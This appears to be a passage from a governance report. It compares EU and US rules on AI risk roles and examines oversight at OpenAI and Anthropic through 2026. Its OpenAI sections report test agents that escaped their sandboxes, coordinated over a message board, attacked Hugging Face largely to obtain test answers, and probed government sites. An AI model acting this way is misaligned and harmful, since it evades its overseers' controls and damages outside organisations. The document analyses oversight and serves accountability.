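| EU code, Commitment 8 | Requires the role; names a board committee or other independent body | Requires the role; names executives who run research or products | Requires the role; names an executive who does not run research or products | Requires the role; names a head of internal audit or similar |
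| SB 53 (California) | Requires quarterly sharing of staff reports with directors; committee open | Open | Open | Open |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | – | – | – | Requires an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| SB 813 (California, as introduced) | – | – | – | Offers optional certification by private bodies |
| AB 1405 (California, as introduced) | – | – | – | Sets rules for auditors |
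| White House accord | Names a board committee, without legal force | – | – | Names an outside auditor, without legal force |

The penalties differ even more than the roles. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the European maximum of 3% of turnover is $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53. If a month's delay would cost that developer $20 million, a single SB 53 penalty gives it little financial reason to wait. The European maximum would give it enough reason only if it thought the chance of being fined that amount was above about 7% (20/300).

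### Do prescribed roles only produce paperwork?

Critics of prescribed roles can point to JPMorgan. The bank's structure in 2012 would have matched the roles in Commitment 8 quite well, but its risk officers still did not stop that year's trading loss.

An AI developer could fill every role in the same way. Suppose the invented company appoints a chief risk officer with two staff and no computing budget. The officer and staff copy the chief scientific officer's figures into a document with a new title. A board committee discusses the document twice a year, and the head of internal audit confirms that it exists. On paper, the company has a good claim to the presumption in Commitment 8. It has also spent money on governance and may feel safer, which is the false security that Davies and Zhivitskaya worried about.

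The measures on resources and culture are meant to prevent this, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that two people without computing power are not enough. But words such as "appropriate" are very open to interpretation. The regulator would also need staff who understand the tests well enough to recognise a copied assessment. The code's drafters recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people largely for this reason.

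The case for requiring specific roles is stronger at AI developers than at banks because, as Schuett found, AI labs usually started without internal auditors or a risk management team. Requiring a role can change a lot where nobody holds it, but little where a capable person already does. A developer may also fall behind its rivals if it alone appoints a demanding chief risk officer, whereas a common rule slows every developer that follows it.

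AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code would probably shift developers towards safer practices. The first year offers limited support for this. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code before their models attacked outside organisations during tests, so signing was not enough to keep tests contained. These failures do not show that Commitment 8 is useless, since the AI Office gave signatories time to implement the code and the incidents may have had technical causes that no committee would have caught.

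On balance, the prescribed roles are worth having, mainly because they make it harder for a company to leave a risk with nobody in charge. But their existence is weak evidence that the people in them have influence. The AI Office could learn more about that influence from disagreements than from organisation charts. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and provide evidence of them on request, so the Office could ask for every case in the past year in which the chief risk officer and the risk owner disagreed, and what the company did next. A developer that released several powerful models and could not produce any such case should have to explain why.

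## OpenAI and the board committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors, can hold back a model that the chief executive wants to release. Commitment 8 gives nobody such a veto. OpenAI paused training or held back models several times in 2026, mostly after its models had escaped the limits it set for them. It is usually unclear whether the committee, the safety staff or the executives who run development made the decision.

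### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI started as a charity, and in 2023 the charity's board still controlled its business. The directors had no duty to make money for investors and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave almost no details.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had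 not caused the dismissal.

The crisis was therefore a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. It did show that a board's legal power is of little use when employees can leave and take essential knowledge with them. The directors were also badly informed. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Delaying one model should be easier than dismissing the chief executive, since a month's delay is unlikely to make hundreds of people resign, but directors can only do it if they hear about the danger in time.

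### From the risk leads to the committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, became its chair. OpenAI reported at the time that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its new model o1 and would keep receiving reports on models before and after release. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

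The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework, sets out what happens before a decision reaches the directors. For a model with strong hacking skills, the steps are roughly these:

1. The research lead for cyber risk and their staff test the model and report on its abilities and safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation.
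3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts the residual risk.
4. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and ask for more information, and the directors can reverse it.

The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs suitable safeguards during development, and OpenAI must stop further development until it has them.

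OpenAI's chief executive thus both runs the business and accepts the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group can tell him that a model is not ready, but he can release it anyway unless the directors step in. In the US Navy's submarine programme, by contrast, a manager cannot choose an option that the engineers have rejected.

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". At other times, he said, it had held up a release by asking for more data before its final review. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes the testimony.

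This sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than read reports. But it comes from the committee's own chair, and in the passages the coalition quotes, Kolter does not give the models, the dates or the reasons. It is also hard to say whether two formal delays is a lot without knowing how many releases the committee reviewed. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked for delays only when they were willing to grant them.

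### The terms of October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain lists them, and these matter most for risk oversight:

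- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security, and it can require safeguards, including halting a release.
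- The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the company's board meetings.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources that it reasonably needs.
- Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the Foundation's board.

OpenAI's rule about the mission is stricter than Delaware's usual rule for public benefit corporations, whose directors balance a public purpose against profit. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a delay cost 10 units, so even a board that cared about the public would launch if the chance of an accident were below 1%. Directors who followed OpenAI's rule would ignore any part of the 10 units that was lost profit, and might wait even if the chance of an accident were only 0.1%. They could still count the public's losses from a delay, for instance if hospitals were waiting for a model that finds weaknesses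 in their software.

The right of approval could also be stronger than the power in the Preparedness Framework. The framework lets directors reverse a decision the chief executive has already made, so a release goes ahead if they are slow or uninformed. If every release needed their approval, none could go ahead until they gave it. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee looks at some models before release.

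OpenAI has not published the contract that contains this right, so outsiders do not know which actions it covers. The coalition asks OpenAI to publish the wording. If "safety and security" covers only releases, the committee has no authority over a dangerous experiment inside the company.

Critics also object to the overlap between the two boards. In the summer of 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but this power is a weak check when nine of the ten people who hold it would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. Not For Private Gain also counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Most of the board is still independent by a narrow definition, because Altman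 is the only director who works for the company.

One advantage of shared directors is that they hear about the company's plans at its own board meetings and depend less on briefings prepared for outsiders. The 2023 board had full control over OpenAI and still did not know about a product launch beforehand. But shared directors must switch loyalties between meetings, and because of this difficulty the agreement requires yearly training on their duties to each board.

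### Two frameworks and an Irish board

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's SB 53 and the European code. Its section on responsibility for risk names companies rather than individuals. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the EU, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

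This fits Commitment 8 only loosely. The code specifies a committee of the board or another suitable independent body, but a parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors. The framework does not name these directors or describe how they would learn what happens in the research labs in San Francisco. They could perhaps refuse to offer a model in Europe, since their company is the legal provider there, but it is hard to see how they could stop a training run or an internal test in California, where much of the risk arises.

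The framework is more precise about changes to its text. The Safety Advisory Group, several named officers and the executive leadership may propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which does not necessarily mean that either must approve them.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it says OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, whereas the older policy commits OpenAI to working with them. It applies mainly to models in public use, and to internal models only in some cases. It also drops the requirement to stop development at the Critical level.

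OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to legal requirements. This is a reasonable way to organise two policies, but SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under that law, and OpenAI has designated the new document, which is the weaker of the two. If the chief executive ignored the Safety Advisory Group, he might breach the company's own policy without breaking the law. OpenAI could answer that the new document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company makes release decisions, but a court might not treat that reference as a promise.

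The distinction had already mattered in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cyber risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments and had therefore violated SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this.

### What staff knew before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into computer systems. It had turned off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep the models' agents away from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and some 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, largely to find answers to their test.

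OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report let readers trace who knew what. Since 12 May, the agents had been leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI calls this a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn what this meant |
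| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a hacking evaluation and its use of a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the internal service | They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and began closing the gaps |
| 7 July | Leaders did not yet understand the message board's importance | Evaluations resumed |
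| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and informed Hugging Face |

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the restart, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July.

The entry for 27 June is the most awkward for OpenAI because it shows that responders had found the message board eight days before the July outage. The leaders who handled that outage either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. The warning was lost between one group of responders and the people in charge of the next response, not on its way up through many layers of management.

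Neither account names an executive responsible for keeping the agents inside their sandboxes. The research side ran the evaluations, a security team repaired the service, and on-call staff advised on whether to stop. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes "centralizing" its incident response, which suggests that responsibility had been spread out. In a risk register like the one Campos and colleagues recommend, a missing owner for the risk of agents escaping during testing would have been easy to see.

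The wording of the 27 June advice also recalls NASA, where managers asked whether anyone had a "requirement" for photographs of Columbia's wing. Asking whether a stop is required puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop. A different rule would have suspended the evaluation until somebody could show that the agents were still contained.

OpenAI deserves some allowance for hindsight. The agents used previously unknown weaknesses, and the responders in July fixed those they had found and told the software's maker. OpenAI also published a long, embarrassing account of its own case and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious, partly because OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before.

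### What the committee did

On 21 July, the day it disclosed its part in the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. The company had tightened the controls on its research systems, which slowed its research, and was regularly briefing the committee on the controls and their effects. A week later, it said it would also take the finished review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way.

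All of this came after the attack. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. It is also not public whether the restart on 7 July went to the Safety Advisory Group, to Altman or to the directors.

The committee's best-known power, to stop a release, would not have helped, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The danger came from a test meant to make later releases safer. Under the three lines model, testers are supposed to help challenge the builders, but here the test itself was risky and needed someone to challenge it.

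Boeing's rule that management must tell directors about serious incidents, normally within 24 hours, would have been more useful. If OpenAI had applied such a rule to agents taking control of an internal system, the committee would have heard by about 6 July, the day before the evaluations resumed. The directors might still have approved the restart, because the engineers thought they had fixed the problem. But a director could have asked whether anything like this had happened before, which would have required someone to check.

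A committee also needs people who can follow up on the answer. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was asked whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, so his remark may not reflect how he sees the committee, but it does confirm that the directors rely on the same company specialists they are supposed to check.

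### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

When Schuett wrote in 2023 that AI labs lacked a risk management team, the one exception he noted was OpenAI's Preparedness team. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed the report and quoted a company spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

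Both accounts describe senior people who are each responsible for one kind of risk. The *Financial Times* reported that they work within existing teams, and OpenAI stressed that they share a boss. The newspaper did not withdraw its report, and Constantin admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

The new arrangement has an advantage if each leader works closely with the people who build the relevant safeguards, for the same reasons that banks make business staff the owners of risk. Its weakness is that a risk spanning several subjects may have no clear owner. The July attack involved hacking skills, agents that ignored their instructions, and poor security in the research systems. A cyber lead could have seen it as a problem for the security team, while the security team could have seen it as a problem with the model's training.

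Jain's role is important because she may be the only person below the chief executive who sees all the risks together. The spokesperson did not say who appoints her, who sets her pay, or whether she can go to the committee without asking Altman. The reply came during a period of turnover. OpenAI's head of safety systems had announced his departure in July, days before the attack.

### August's pauses and a new director

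On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the Critical level for cyber risk. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models it planned to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the Preparedness Framework. That run resumed on 28 August.

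These pauses seem partly due to the framework, which requires a stop at the Critical level. Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI credit for this but points out that the company had promised to update the framework before any model became that dangerous. OpenAI had last revised the document in April 2025, and it still did not describe the safeguards that a Critical model needs. When the company formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it listed measures such as isolated testing and extra monitoring, but the coalition complains that OpenAI was choosing them as it went along. A chief executive who writes the standard while deciding whether the model meets it has a great deal of freedom, and his advisers have few written requirements to hold him to.

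In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano worked at OpenAI as a researcher from 2017 to 2021 and then evaluated frontier models for the US government. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, about seven weeks before the late-October deadline. If nobody else joined or left, nine of eleven directors now serve on both boards.

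In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reported the statement as a warning from a board member.

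OpenAI deserves credit for choosing a director who would write this in public. Christiano's background should also make him harder to reassure with a tidy summary. He can ask better questions about a test, but he would still need staff and computing power to repeat it. He advised outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee has so far made that difficult by publishing little about its decisions.

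### The Medicare portal and the September stop

The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, including a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI was slow to disclose the probing, although by then it had been answering questions about Hugging Face for two months.

A company can tell regulators and its own directors about an incident without announcing it, so a late announcement does not prove that they heard late too. It is not public whether the committee's members knew about the incident at the time. If they did, they accepted the delay, perhaps so that staff could finish investigating. If they learned when the public did, the briefings that OpenAI had described in July left out something important.

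On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network controls and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and then most other work with its strongest models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology site, says the pause lasted 11 days, based on OpenAI's later account. The Associated Press linked the pause to the government websites, while OpenAI's own report said the 20 September escape triggered it. The company reacted much faster than it had in June, when its staff saw agents misbehave and let the evaluation continue.

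On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. The chain exists for release decisions like this one, but it is not public whether the Safety Advisory Group advised against release, or whether Altman or the committee made the decision.

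### Who stopped what

| Stop | Who or what raised the problem | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Two delayed releases, before May 2026 | Not public | The Safety and Security Committee, by formal request |
| Hacking evaluations, 19–20 July | Security monitoring | OpenAI staff responding to the incident; no executive named |
| Training and other work, August | Concern about Astra's hacking skills, and the July attack | Announced by the company; the committee's part is not public |
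| Most work with the strongest models, September | A model's escape during training | Announced by the company; the committee's part is not public |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Not public |

The committee may have played a larger part than this table shows. Directors often get their way by asking questions, and an executive who expects them to refuse may withdraw a proposal before they vote. A company whose managers stop dangerous work themselves is also better off than one whose directors must keep overruling them. Altman and Brockman accepted long pauses despite a strong commercial interest in continuing.

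They were under heavy pressure, however. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 10 September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation and called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not done more once its researchers knew of the agents' behaviour. Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, called the company's answers to his questions insufficient and complained that it had not released the agents' logs. Another attack in those weeks could have harmed OpenAI more than a pause did. The stops of August and September are therefore weak evidence of what its executives would do if a danger were known only inside the company.

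Restarts would reveal more than stops about the committee's role. Managers who stop work on their own authority can normally resume it the same way, as OpenAI's staff did on 7 July. The company restarted its largest training run ten days after announcing that it was on hold, and the September stop ended after 11 days. Requiring the committee to approve each restart would be a real safeguard, because the people who want to continue would have to convince someone who does not run the schedule. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose, in the annual report that the attorneys general require, when the committee used its powers and how it learned of each incident.

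### The lawsuit and the November statement

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI and the Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, and obstructing his investigation. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

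These are allegations, and one of them conflicts with OpenAI's account. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to the company's reports, its own monitoring found the agents and OpenAI then informed Hugging Face. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI counts, since an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and a swarm that attacks another company could each be one event.

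The state is suing the Foundation as well as the company, and the Foundation's board holds the committee that is supposed to supervise the company. The legal claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, not a breach of the restructuring terms. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. A judge could then impose the kind of limits that the directors could have imposed themselves.

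OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the California attorney general's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the company's work since July, including detailed technical reports and stronger safeguards. That week, Brockman said that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI had also ruled out listing its shares in 2026, citing safety, and had invited outside evaluators to test its models.

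Two days after the suit, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company now controls models during research, in internal use and after release. Developers of a new model must build a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model behaves as intended, and keep adding to it throughout training. This moves the burden of proof in the direction the Columbia investigators wanted. IT之家 also describes a "Control Room" that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. Research teams don't have to build their own shutdown mechanism, so a team can't leave it out to save time.

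On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, and a rule that no developer passes certain thresholds until it can show that its safeguards are sufficient. According to the summary of the essay in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI lost competitive ground by pausing its most capable models in September, without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. This account candidly describes the conflict of interest that every risk owner at a developer faces. Shared rules would reduce that conflict, but they would not settle who inside OpenAI decides that a safety case is good enough.

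The same is true of the 35-second control. On 27 June, the people on call looked at what the agents were doing and advised that nobody needed to stop them, so OpenAI's problem was not the lack of a fast way to stop the evaluation.

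## Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, board and trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. On paper, this arrangement is stronger than OpenAI's, where the chief executive can overrule his safety advisers unless the directors step in. How much stronger it is depends on what other work the officer does and on who can overrule the trust.

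### From risk assessment to release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's main safety framework. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the company's models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. It goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
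2. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, and what the company may develop or release as a result.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust.

The internal criticism could give Anthropic's directors more than management's view of a problem, which was often all that Boeing's directors heard. But Anthropic's directors receive the criticism only after the two executives have decided.

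The board and the trust must both approve the report themselves in one case, when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already create so much. The policy does not specify who judges whether a decision relies heavily on this argument.

Anthropic also does not publish a Risk Report with every release. If it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than earlier ones, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model used only inside the company, it must do so within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. The four steps do not cover these separate analyses. If the invented company followed this policy and launched its hacking model between two reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to approve the launch, but the directors might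 not see an assessment beforehand.

The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto.

### Is the officer an owner or a challenger?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The policy does not name the officer, but Kaplan apparently still held the post in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz lists the chief science officer, the CEO, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as having a veto over big advances.

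SaferAI's 2025 review found that the policy left open whether the officer owns risks or challenges those who do. In version 3.4, some of the officer's duties still suggest the first role and others the second.

| The officer's duty | Whose work this resembles |
|---|---|
| Approve decisions to develop or deploy models | A risk owner's, or a technical authority's |
| Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including resources | A risk owner's |
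| Check major contracts against the policy | A chief risk officer's |
| Receive and deal with reports that someone has broken the policy | A chief risk officer's |
| Interpret the policy and propose changes to it | A technical authority's |

If both executives must agree before a release, the officer can refuse permission, a power no risk officer had at JPMorgan. A technical authority also has this power but is independent of the builders, whereas a chief science officer is a senior figure in the part of the company that builds the models. Kaplan also held about 242 million shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

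His shares give him more to lose from an accident than most employees have. In the earlier example of a delayed release, a founder with a large stake would probably decide more like the company than like an ordinary risk owner, but would still launch in many cases where society would gain from waiting.

Kaplan is best understood as a risk owner with a veto. There is a good case for giving this job to someone who understands the models and can stop work on them, just as there is for having business staff own risk at a bank. But the company then needs another senior person to challenge him, and the Responsible Scaling Policy does not create that post. Under the arrangement in the European code, which Anthropic has signed, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research. Anthropic could appoint such an executive under a different document, since it keeps separate frameworks for its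 legal duties.

Employees provide some of the missing scrutiny. At least 200 of them must receive each Risk Report without redactions. Employees can anonymously raise suspected breaches of the policy with the officer or with an executive who does not report to him. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one possible recipient must be a director. The board hears about all complaints quarterly, and promptly if Anthropic confirms one that involves a material safety risk. However, the employees who raise concerns cannot hold back a release.

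### Who controls the trust, and who can overrule it

In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic described the trust as a body of five people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise that would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, so investors have no vote on who joins. Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, was chair when Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026.

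The trust can elect and remove its directors, but according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it cannot directly dismiss Amodei and generally has no vote on other shareholder matters. In April 2026 it also gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In a dispute about one model, this power could be more useful than its vote on directors, because the trust can get a second estimate without replacing anyone.

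Shortly before the listing, the trust lacked a majority on the board because one of its four seats was vacant. loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the board had seven seats in early October. Ordinary shareholders had elected Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, while investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. That left three directors on each side, and Amodei could break a tie. If the directors had split this way over a release that he wanted, he would have had the deciding vote.

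The listing on 19 November gave the seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Public investors have the other 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster releases. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports a warning in the company's prospectus that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

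It is harder to establish who could remove the trust's powers. Before the listing, nobody could convert its special share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. However, loops presumed that the trust agreement, which is not public, lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people who build the models could remove the main outside check on their work. OpenAI's employees did something similar in November 2023 by threatening to resign, but Anthropic's rules would formally allow it.

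The founders might never use this power, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have left. But he thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance and less so to AI safety. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a commenter on the 2023 announcement argued that the board of a public benefit corporation could dismiss its chief executive at great cost to shareholders and still win in court, but doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice. Trustees may be slow to replace directors over a test result they cannot assess themselves.

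*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, describes the board's safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, and the trust elected both. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is exempt from the stock exchange's rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

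### Dropping the pledge to pause

The first test of this structure was a decision to weaken the policy. The original version committed Anthropic to pause training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind their abilities. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not always require a full pause. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime, regardless of what other developers did.

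Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February. The policy requires a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. Anthropic must delay if it clearly leads its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse.

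Under the current rules, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such a change and the directors approve it. Anthropic calls these rules similar to the earlier ones, so the February decision was probably made the same way. The trust's disagreement would not have blocked it.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Kaplan telling *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The executive apparently responsible for carrying out the policy was therefore also publicly defending its relaxation. This is natural for someone who owns the policy, but a challenger would have been expected to argue against the change before the board.

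According to the policy, if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the strongest models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* adds a second reason, the lack of agreement on federal regulation in the United States.

Suppose, as an illustration, that each of five developers adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, for a total of 5%. If Anthropic pauses, the total falls to 4%. If it continues, and its research and example cut each of its four rivals' contributions by 0.3 points, the total falls to 3.8%, so continuing is safer. If they cut each contribution by only 0.2 points, the total is 4.2%, and pausing would have been safer. Continuing is therefore safer only if the cut per rival is larger than 0.25 points. Nobody can measure that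 effect, and the company estimating it would profit from continuing, so it matters that the board and the trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had announced the change in advance, but argued that it had still broken promises people had relied on. He thought this would make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another later. In a second essay, he described the new version as a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who had advocated the change, responded to this kind of criticism by arguing that the specific commitments had themselves been a mistake and that ambitious goals work better.

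In April, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. It paused on 30 November, eleven days after listing its shares. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of the next one from November to January. He called the delays costly and said the six-week postponement was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

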